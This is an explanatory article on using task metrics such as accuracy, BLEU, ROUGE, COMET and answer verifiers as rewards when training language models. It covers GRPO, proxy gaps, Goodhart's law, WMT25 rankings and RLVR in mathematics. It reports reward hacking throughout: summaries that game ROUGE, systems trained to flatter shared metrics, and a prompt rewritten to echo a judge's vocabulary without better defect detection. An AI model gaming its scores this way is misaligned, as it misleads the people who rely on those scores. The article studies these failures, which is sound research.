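# Task metrics as rewards: when accuracy and similar scores stop tracking the intended goal

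## How a task metric takes the place of a reward

Developers build modern AI systems by optimisation, which means adjusting the system until a chosen number improves. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, that number is the reward. The model earns a reward for each attempt, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Ideally the reward would express what the designers want, but nobody knows how to put that into a formula for a model that writes text. Designers therefore often use a score that a program can compute, such as the share of answers that match an answer key or the overlap of words with a reference translation. Such a score usually tracks quality fairly well when nobody is optimising it. Optimisation weakens this link because some ways of raising the score don't improve quality.

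### Goal, metric, loss and reward

Suppose a company wants a model that answers chemistry exam questions. The *intended goal* is answers that a student could learn from, with sound working as well as a correct result. Measuring that takes a chemist who reads each answer. A *task metric* is a score calculated by a fixed rule. Here it is accuracy, the share of final answers that match the answer key. The *loss* is the quantity that ordinary training lowers by following its slope. For language models, this is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next word of an existing text. The *reward* is the number that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise. It can come from the chemist, a second model that predicts the chemist's marks, or the answer key.

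A *proxy* is any measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the intended goal. The loss and the metric are both proxies here. Strictly speaking, the chemist's mark is also a proxy, since chemists get tired and miss things, but it is much closer to the goal.

### Three swaps

The metric can replace something else at three points in making such a model. The first is training, where it can replace the likelihood of the next word. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described two mismatches that led researchers to try this. Text-generating models trained on cross-entropy, one word at a time, but researchers judged them on BLEU or ROUGE, which count the word sequences that a whole output shares with a reference text. The models also trained only on continuing human-written words, but at test time they had to continue their own,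 so early mistakes compounded. Training directly on BLEU or ROUGE removed both mismatches. Likelihood was also an imperfect guide, since it penalises the chemistry model for a right answer worded differently from the textbook's. Replacing it with the metric brings training closer to the test, but whether that also brings training closer to the goal depends on how well the test measures the goal.

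The second swap replaces a reward that a model has learned from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and the main model is trained to raise the predicted preference. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, kept that objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed positive reward to answers it can confirm and 0 to all others. The recipe introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the program that checks the answers is called the *verifier*. For the chemistry model, the answer key replaces a simulated examiner. The examiner could make mistakes, but it had learned from people who could read the whole answer, while the key covers only the last line.

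In the third swap, the metric replaces direct judgment when people evaluate models and choose between them. For example, a team trains twenty versions of the chemistry model and ships the one with the best exam score, without a chemist reading what any of them wrote. This practice is routine. Ranzato and colleagues also kept whichever model did best on a validation set. Choosing a model this way is still optimisation, even though it requires no gradient. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats training, selection among outputs and the rewriting of prompts as three routes to the same failure. In one case it describes from a production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate that an automated judge gave the model's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The model's job was to identify defects, and its precision at doing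 so did not change.

### Why accuracy has no usable slope

Ordinary training calculates how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters moved a little. This doesn't work with accuracy, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the score the same. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is C, and the model gives B a probability of 0.40 and C a probability of 0.35. It picks B and scores 0. If a small change to the parameters raises C to 0.36, the score is still 0. The slope is zero until C overtakes B, at which point the score jumps to 1 and the slope is undefined. Cross-entropy, by contrast, falls from 1.050 to 1.022 with the same small change. BLEU and ROUGE have the same problem as accuracy. Smooth losses such as cross-entropy therefore remained the standard choice for training, even when the metric was what everyone cared about.

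Policy-gradient methods get round it by letting the model draw its answer at random from its own probabilities and then working on the average score. Write π(y|x) for the *policy*, the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and r(x,y) for the score of that answer. The average score is

J = Σ π(y|x) · r(x,y), summed over all possible answers y.

Each r is a fixed number, but the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, so J has a slope even though r has none. Since the slope of π equals π times the slope of log π, the slope of J is the average, over answers drawn from the model, of

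r(x,y) × the slope of log π(y|x).

The score is used only as a multiplier, so it doesn't have to be differentiable and can come from a string comparison, a compiler or a person. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, dates from 1992. The survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives BLEU and ROUGE as examples of metrics that researchers have optimised with it.

The full sum for a written answer is too large to compute, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word answers. The algorithm instead samples a few answers and reinforces each in proportion to its score. The resulting estimates of the slope are noisy, so practitioners subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the average score, from each score. This reduces the noise without changing the slope on average. The update then makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those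 that score below it less likely.

A model that starts out generating random text also almost never samples an answer that scores. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in reasonable time on any of their tasks, so they had to start from a model already trained with cross-entropy. Reinforcement learning on text mostly redistributes probability among answers the model can already produce, including wrong answers that happen to pass.

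### One update of GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used descendant of REINFORCE. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second network to supply the baseline, whereas GRPO draws a group of answers to the same question and uses their mean score as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* paired the algorithm with a learned reward model. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied it to reasoning problems with rule-based scores in place of the learned model.

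Let the chemistry model write eight answers to one question, and let the key accept three. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s.

1. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. (Some software divides by seven in place of eight when averaging the squared deviations. The result is then 0.518 and the advantages shrink a little.)
3. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. An accepted answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.
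4. The update raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. Three pushes of +1.29 balance five of −0.77.

Clipping and a KL penalty both limit how much an update changes the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to move an answer's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value. The KL penalty discourages longer-term drift by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy.

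Suppose that one of the three accepted answers reached the right option through wrong chemistry. This answer is a *false positive*, because the verifier accepts it although it fails the intended goal. It receives an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two sound answers, because the reward is the only property of an answer that the formula uses. If the chemist had marked the answers, the rewards would have been two 1s and six 0s, and the advantages +1.73 and −0.58. The false positive therefore gets +1.29 instead of −0.58, and each sound answer's advantage is about a quarter smaller. In the *DeepSeekMath* version that uses whole-answer scores, every token (a word or piece of a word) gets the advantage of the whole answer, so the faulty steps are reinforced as much as the correct ones.

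An accepted answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group pass. If a fraction p of the group passes, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p), or +2.65 when only one answer in eight passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. On a very hard question, the only accepted answer may well have passed by luck, yet it gets twice the advantage of the false positive in the example. When all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. The standard deviation is then also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it before dividing, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does in its description of GRPO for rewards of 0 and 1.

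The example follows one question, but a real model answers thousands with the same parameters, so an update on one question changes its behaviour on the others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how this affects false positives. In theory, their share of accepted answers to a question should stay the same, because the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence multiplies the starting probability of every accepted answer, right or wrong, by the same factor.

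One experiment trained a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, a setup small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. The verifier accepted one wrong answer per problem, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same one. Before training, 12.8% of the rewarded probability fell on wrong answers. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems rejected the same string and made it less likely. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0%. That figure is uncertain, because the ten runs behind it ranged from 2% to 56%, and whether the share rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate. The effect of sharing a wrong answer across problems was more consistent. It appeared at every learning rate at which training converged,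 and it disappeared when each problem had its own parameters. Training may therefore correct for an answer-key error that affects one question, while a wrong answer accepted on every question is more likely to persist.

### Proxy gap and reward hacking

Some notation makes it possible to compare cases. R(x,y) is the intended reward, the mark that a perfectly informed judge would give to answer y on question x. R̂(x,y), read "R-hat", is the proxy that the system is in fact optimised against. J(π) and Ĵ(π) are the averages of the two over the answers that policy π gives. The *proxy gap* is

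g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π).

In the group of eight, the proxy average is 0.375 and the intended average is 0.25, a gap of 0.125. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calls the difference between the proxy and intended rewards for a single action the "reward gap".

Wahi cautions that the measure is meaningful only when both scores share a scale, and that nobody observes R itself, so any figure for J comes from some better but still imperfect check. A gap can also be harmless. If a marker adds five points to every script, the gap is five points but the ranking of answers stays the same.

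Wahi uses a small calculation to show how the gap between proxy score and intended reward changes as selection on the proxy gets stronger. A model can give five outputs. The best output has an intended reward of 0.90 and comes up 16% of the time. Two rare outputs have intended rewards of 0.40 and 0.10 but proxy scores of 0.92 and 1.00. The system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which is called best-of-n. Wahi's numbers give the following averages.

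| Outputs drawn (n) | Proxy Ĵ | Intended J | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Moderate selection more than doubles the intended score, but heavy selection then erases the gain. This rise and fall depends on which outputs the scorer misjudges. A second scorer in the same calculation overrates the most common output, which is worthless, and selecting with this scorer lowers the intended score from 0.31 to 0.18 after only two draws.

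Broadly, *reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward in a way that fails the intended goal, but researchers draw the boundary in different places. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, a condition so strict that hardly any useful proxy meets it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the policy it is compared with, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. By that test, the row for 100 draws shows hacking and the row for eight does not, even though the two outputs that the scorer overrates make up a quarter of those kept at eight draws. The broad definition counts those outputs as hacking too, which suits cases where a system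 improves overall but cheats part of the time. The narrower definition has the advantage of requiring only a single comparison.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than machine learning and comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it to argue that interest rates alone could control the money supply, and in 1971 the authorities dropped their direct limits on bank lending. Within about two years, the relation for the main measure of money had broken down. Charles Goodhart, who had helped to estimate it, thought this was largely because the new regime had led banks to compete for deposits by offering much better rates. Other countries had similar trouble, and almost everywhere the relation failed worst for the measure of money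 that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart half-jokingly proposed a law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about people who know what their assessors count and adapt to it, and the banks of 1972 were likewise pursuing their own interests. The GRPO example requires no such awareness or self-interest, because training makes a false positive more probable when it scores, whether or not anything in the model represents the flaw in the answer key. Later writers have distinguished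 several kinds of failure that the law covers.

### Why designers make the swap anyway

Scale is one reason to use a task metric as the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps. That is about 5.3 million answers, more than any panel of experts could read. A program can mark each answer in a moment, and another laboratory using the same program would give the same answers the same marks.

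The other reason is resistance to manipulation, and it is the stronger reason for the second swap. A learned reward model is a neural network that scores some bad outputs too highly, and a policy under heavy training will drift toward those outputs. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) recommends rule-based checks wherever a question allows them because they resist exploitation. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same reason for not using neural reward models for reasoning tasks, and adds that retraining them takes extra resources.

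In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers for mathematics on answers from a strong open model. More than 99% of the answers that the verifiers accepted were right, but on average they recognised only 86% of the right answers and rejected the rest, often over a difference in format. If 50 answers in 100 are right, such a verifier passes about 43, so the proxy gap is negative. These figures cover final answers only and don't count flawed working behind a right answer. When Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck the rejected answers, the trained policy's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. Fine-tuning the same small model made it a more accurate verifier, but this backfired in training because the policy found patterns that the fine-tuned version wrongly accepted.

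Such rules are possible only where a program can check the answer. For general requests, *DeepSeek-R1* instead used learned reward models of helpfulness and safety. It used them for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

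## BLEU and ROUGE as rewards in translation and summarisation

Machine translation and summarisation had standard metrics long before neural networks did either job well, so researchers tried training on those metrics early. Ranzato and colleagues showed how in 2015. Larger projects soon repeated the experiment and also asked people to rate the outputs, so they had both metric scores and a measure close to the intended goal.

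### How the two scores count overlap

BLEU, the usual score for translation, compares a system's output with a reference translation, normally written by a person. It calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. These runs are known as n-grams. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, is a family of measures. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Papers often report ROUGE as an F-score, which balances the share of the output that matches the reference against the share of the reference that the output recovers.

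Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the plan on Monday." Two systems produce the following translations, scored here from 0 to 100.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee approved the plan on Monday. | 49 | 86 | 86 |
| On Monday the panel turned down the proposal. | 0 | 53 | 27 |

The translation with "approved" reverses the meaning, but six of its seven words match the reference. The correct translation has only "on", "Monday" and two uses of "the" in common with the reference. No run of three words matches, so the shares for three-word and four-word runs are both zero, which makes the BLEU score zero.

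Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, recall two weaknesses of BLEU that critics had described by 2006. Rearranging a translation's phrases barely changes its score, even if the new order is odd. When the output uses words that are not in the reference, BLEU cannot distinguish a good paraphrase from a serious mistake. Such errors matter less when the systems being compared differ widely, because a much better system usually shares more words with the references. They matter more when comparing the best systems with each other. Shu and colleagues cite an analysis of a 2019 translation contest in which almost every automatic metric lost its correlation with human judgment, or showed a negative one, when only the few best systems were compared.

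### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known early test, on the neural network that would replace Google's phrase-based translator. The researchers first trained the network to maximise likelihood until it stopped improving, then refined it by reinforcement learning with a variant of BLEU as the reward.

BLEU makes a poor reward for single sentences, since its designers meant it for whole collections of text and many decent sentences score zero. Wu and colleagues therefore used a variant they called GLEU. It pools runs of one to four words, computes the share of the output's runs that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's runs that appear in the output, and takes the smaller of the two. GLEU removes the zero, but it still gives the wrong translation above 0.59 and the right one 0.19.

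The refinement stage maximised

0.017 × (log-likelihood of the reference translation) + (expected GLEU of the model's own translations).

The log-likelihood term still matters at a weight of 0.017, because the log-likelihood of a whole sentence is much larger in magnitude than a score between 0 and 1. Training subtracted a baseline from each translation's reward, which was the mean GLEU of 15 translations sampled for the same sentence. GRPO later did much the same with its groups of answers.

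For the human test, bilingual raters scored French translations of 500 English sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Each neural system was an ensemble of eight separately trained models.

| Translation | BLEU | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, refined with GLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

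Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one added 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points. Reinforcement learning added another 0.81 BLEU points, which at the same ratio should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02.

Wu and colleagues offered three possible explanations: the sample of 500 was small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match translation quality as people perceive it. The results in the table aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. If individual ratings varied by about one point, the standard error of the difference between two systems would be about 0.06, so a true gain of 0.14 could have gone undetected. The experiment therefore gives no evidence of a gain, but it doesn't show that the reward did harm.

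Other figures suggest that part of the BLEU gain was real but could also be achieved by changing how the system searched for translations. When it searched by probability alone, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development set from 30.3 to 32.0. Adjusting the search to discourage short and incomplete translations raised the likelihood-only model to 31.4 and the refined model to 32.2, which halved the difference. Wu and colleagues reasoned that the reward had taught the model to translate the whole sentence, which the adjusted search already encouraged. For English to German, reinforcement learning raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development set but lowered it slightly on the test set, from 24.67 to 24.60.

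Wu et al. (2016) left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because earlier results had cast doubt on whether it improved translations or only BLEU scores. Without it, the neural system still made about 60% fewer errors than the phrase-based one, according to human ratings.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

In summarisation, human raters have judged a model trained on the overlap score alone, a kind of model Google's raters never saw. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The first was trained on likelihood, the second started from the first and trained further with ROUGE-L as its only reward, and the third combined the two objectives. For each article, the reinforcement learning compared the ROUGE-L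 of a randomly sampled summary with that of a summary built from the model's most probable next words, and made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher.

Five crowd workers then rated each version's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 on readability (how well written the summary was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
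|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the lowest readability. The readability drop of more than two and a half points is much harder to attribute to noise than Google's drop of 0.02.

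In one sample, the article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button had missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-trained model's summary began with two sound sentences, then broke up into fragments such as "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and isolated words between full stops. Stray words such as "race" and "and" also occur in the reference summary, so they can add to the overlap without forming a sentence. This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, against 41.6 for the likelihood-only model's. Paulus and colleagues found that short, truncated sentences near the end were the ROUGE-trained model's most common fault. When they tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

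The repair was to bring likelihood back into the objective:

loss = 0.9984 × (ROUGE loss) + 0.0016 × (likelihood loss).

The likelihood term penalises broken sentences that ROUGE does not detect. The mixed model scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 and 2.2 points lower on ROUGE-L than the ROUGE-only model, but raters scored it above both of the others. It also beat the likelihood-only model on every measure in the table, so ROUGE was useful as one part of the objective.

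Neither rating scale measured whether a summary was true. In the Button example, the ROUGE-only model wrote that Button "has out-qualified", a phrase the article used about Lewis Hamilton. The mixed model's summary reads better, but it wrongly describes Button as a team-mate of a driver on another team. Adding likelihood fixed the poor readability that the raters scored, but their ratings cannot show whether it improved accuracy.

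### Scores learned from human ratings

Another fix was to replace word matching with a metric trained on human judgements. BLEURT, which appeared in 2020, is a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and predicts the rating a person would give. It was tuned on human ratings from several years of translation contests. Unlike BLEU, it can recognise that "turned down" means "rejected".

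Shu and colleagues tested whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or teach the system to get high scores with meaningless text. The system generated ten candidate translations for each source sentence, and training raised the probability of the candidate with the best BLEURT score relative to the one with the worst. The average BLEURT score rose by more than 10% for translation into English from each of German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese, while BLEU fell. In the human evaluation, the BLEURT-trained models tended to do better on adequacy and coverage, which measure how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps. Training on a smoothed version of BLEU gave only limited gains, even in BLEU. One reason is that candidates that differ only in words missing from the reference get the same smoothed BLEU score, so the reward can't be used to rank them.

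A fall in BLEU is weak evidence that a system has got worse, and a rise in BLEURT is weak evidence of improvement if the system was trained on BLEURT. Work from 2023 found that models optimised for BLEURT can produce absurd translations that score highly on it.

Summarisation researchers went further and learned the reward from human comparisons collected for that purpose. A 2019 project had trained a reward function on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and people preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of a policy trained on ROUGE. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger project at OpenAI that used Reddit posts. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries, and the team released 64,832 of these comparisons. The method was an early version of the RLHF procedure that developers later applied to general assistants.

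Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points. The reward model also predicted labellers' choices better than ROUGE did, and people preferred the summaries produced by training on it to those produced by training on ROUGE.

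The labellers' choices were also a proxy for summary quality. In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy heavily, and the researchers thought the resulting summaries were poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training labellers closely and checking their choices, and their labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of one person's choices would often be wrong about another's.

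The learned reward also needed a restraint, a KL penalty that discouraged the policy from drifting toward summaries unlike any the reward model had seen. The likelihood term in the work on ROUGE serves a similar purpose. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised much harder against the reward model, people liked the summaries less, even as the predicted score kept rising.

### When related metrics share their errors

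By the early 2020s, translation researchers had several learned metrics, including COMET, xCOMET, CometKiwi and MetricX. Developers began using them to pick training data, choose among candidate translations and supply rewards. Careful teams then evaluated the result with a different metric, which protects against error only if the second metric doesn't share the first one's faults.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption. They define *metric interference* as using the same or related metrics both to build and to evaluate a system. Learned metrics have similar architectures and are trained on similar human ratings, so they may overrate the same translations.

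Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small language model, each on 80,000 example translations from a pool of ten million. They drew one set at random and selected each of the others with a different learned metric. On English to Chinese, each metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selection. Most other scores, including those based on word overlap, were also higher than with random data. For example, training on the set chosen by CometKiwi raised BLEU from 21.7 to 26.2. Selecting data this way probably did help, but the scores don't show which metric selected best.

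The other experiment applied a metric more directly, through minimum Bayes risk decoding. A translation model generated 20 candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the best metric score against the others. This is a form of best-of-n selection in which the other candidates stand in for a reference translation. The table compares ordinary output with the candidates chosen using COMET, again from English to Chinese.

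| Score | Ordinary output | Chosen with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| xCOMET | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |
| chrF (overlap of character runs) | 43.23 | 39.75 |

A team that selected with COMET and checked with xCOMET, CometKiwi or MetricX would have concluded that the translations had improved. BLEURT did not show an improvement for this language pair, but for the other three pairs in the study all the learned metrics moved in the same direction. The problem also occurred with a language model as the judge. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations, its mean score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET and chrF fell.

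The fall in BLEU and chrF does not prove that the translations got worse, because a better translation may use different words, as Shu and colleagues' results illustrate. Human ratings are needed to settle the question, and they were available for the 2024 translation contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. An entry that had chosen its translations with COMET came first in every language pair by automatic metrics, but not by human judgment. For English-to-Chinese, Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion between COMET and human scores as they had found between COMET and other metrics.

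They proposed MintAdjust, a method for estimating the COMET scores a system would have received without interference. It learns to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations from systems that did not optimise any metric, and then replaces the affected system's COMET scores with the predictions. They tested it by measuring how well each metric agreed with people about which of two systems was better, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Over all pairs that included the affected system, MintAdjust reached 0.828, the same as uncorrected COMET. Against only the strongest rivals, it reached 0.685, compared with 0.678 for uncorrected COMET. Using a broader set of systems and only reference-based metrics raised the overall figure to 0.866.

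The more useful finding for practice may be that xCOMET and MetricX, which a careful team would use as substitutes for COMET, matched human judgments no better than COMET did, even though the translations had been selected using COMET. These experiments did not include reinforcement learning, where a metric shapes the model itself over thousands of updates.

### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

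Before the human results of the 2025 contest were ready, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranked the systems by averaging five automatic scores for most language pairs. Three scores came from xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, and two from language models acting as judges. The organisers combined several kinds of score so that no single one would dominate, but warned that this might not be enough. Some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics in the ranking, and some had used the judging method as a reward.

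The entry Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model of 7 billion parameters, came first in every language pair but one. Its training used GRPO with two rewards, a larger version of xCOMET and the same judging method with a different language model as judge. Professional translators and other bilingual annotators then marked errors in the translations and, for most pairs, gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 16 language pairs, five of which appear below. The entry was first in all five by automatic score. The places in the last column count human translators as a competitor and give a range where the differences were not statistically significant.

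| English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Best machine system, human score | Place of Shy-hunyuan-MT by human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |

People placed Shy-hunyuan-MT in the leading group for only three of the 16 language pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the automatic ranking had put first in only one pair, the one where Shy-hunyuan-MT did not rank first.

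Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on the metrics may explain the discrepancy, and note similar drops for other entries that used metrics in training or to choose among candidates. The separate automatic scores for English to Czech fit this explanation. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher than Gemini on all three learned metrics, including xCOMET (0.639 to 0.574), whose larger version had served as the reward. Gemini scored higher with both language-model judges, though by only a tenth of a point with one of them, and the human annotators also rated it higher.

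The Egyptian Arabic result probably has an additional cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect that the task required. Metrics that receive no label for the target language can easily miss this error, so a system could score well with fluent translations in the wrong variety, whether or not it was trained on those metrics. The Japanese result is less certain than its wide gap suggests, because the annotators agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.28.

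By human judgment, Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best openly released model of up to 20 billion parameters in ten language pairs, and it scored above GPT-4.1 for Chinese, Russian and Czech. Comparing the human and automatic rankings shows that the automatic one overrated the model, but it doesn't show whether the metric rewards improved it. Finding out would take human ratings of the same model before and after training with those rewards, like the ratings Google collected in 2016.

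The distortion also affected which systems humans evaluated. The organisers could afford human evaluation for only about 18 systems per language pair, and chose them by automatic ranking. For the rest, the automatic rank was the official result. A system trained on the metrics could therefore take a place in the human evaluation from a better system that was not.

WMT (2026) announced that humans would evaluate all main entries in the next round, except obviously broken systems and possibly the weakest ones if too many teams entered. The organisers also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking. They recommended the previous year's open models as starting points for new entries and published a tutorial on adapting one of them, Shy-hunyuan-MT's model.

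## Final-answer accuracy as the reward in mathematics

BLEU lowers the score of a correct translation when its wording differs from the reference. This difficulty doesn't arise in many mathematics problems, because they have one right answer, usually a number, and a program can check whether the model reached it. Mathematics was therefore a natural place to try RLVR.

### From the boxed answer to the reward

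A typical training step runs as follows.

1. The prompt gives the model a problem and tells it to write out its reasoning, then put the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box.
2. The model writes a group of attempts.
3. A program extracts the contents of the box from each attempt and ignores everything else.
4. The program compares the extracted answer with the key, ideally allowing for differences in form such as 1/2 and 0.5.
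5. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
6. GRPO or a similar algorithm turns these rewards into advantages and makes the matching attempts more likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which came close to this pure form and added only an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek's researchers used no learned reward model here because of the risk of reward hacking. They left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

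Training raised the model's average score from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. Both scores exceed the average of the human competitors. During training, the model's attempts also grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches. The reward didn't score rechecking directly, but rechecking makes correct answers more frequent, so training reinforced it.

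The accuracy reward also didn't measure whether the reasoning was readable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the team first trained on several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly lowered performance. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which the team attributed to the small number of examples. After further training, the final model scored 79.8%.

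### Right answers from wrong reasoning

One AIME problem describes 900 residents who own various combinations of four items, and asks how many own all four. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints a small model's solution to it as a sample of correct reasoning. The solution gives the sum of the four ownership counts as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 + 468 as 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when the solution subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the right answer, 73. A verifier that checks only the final answer would give this solution full reward, and in this case human readers missed the errors too.

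The answer format affects how often such false positives occur. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) expresses their rate as the probability that the reasoning is wrong times the probability that wrong reasoning still ends on the right option. If 60% of a model's attempts contain faulty reasoning and these attempts choose randomly among four options, 15% of all attempts earn an undeserved reward. With ten options, 6% do. Asking for a written number makes lucky guesses much rarer, but it also removes the wrong options, which question-writers design to catch typical mistakes.

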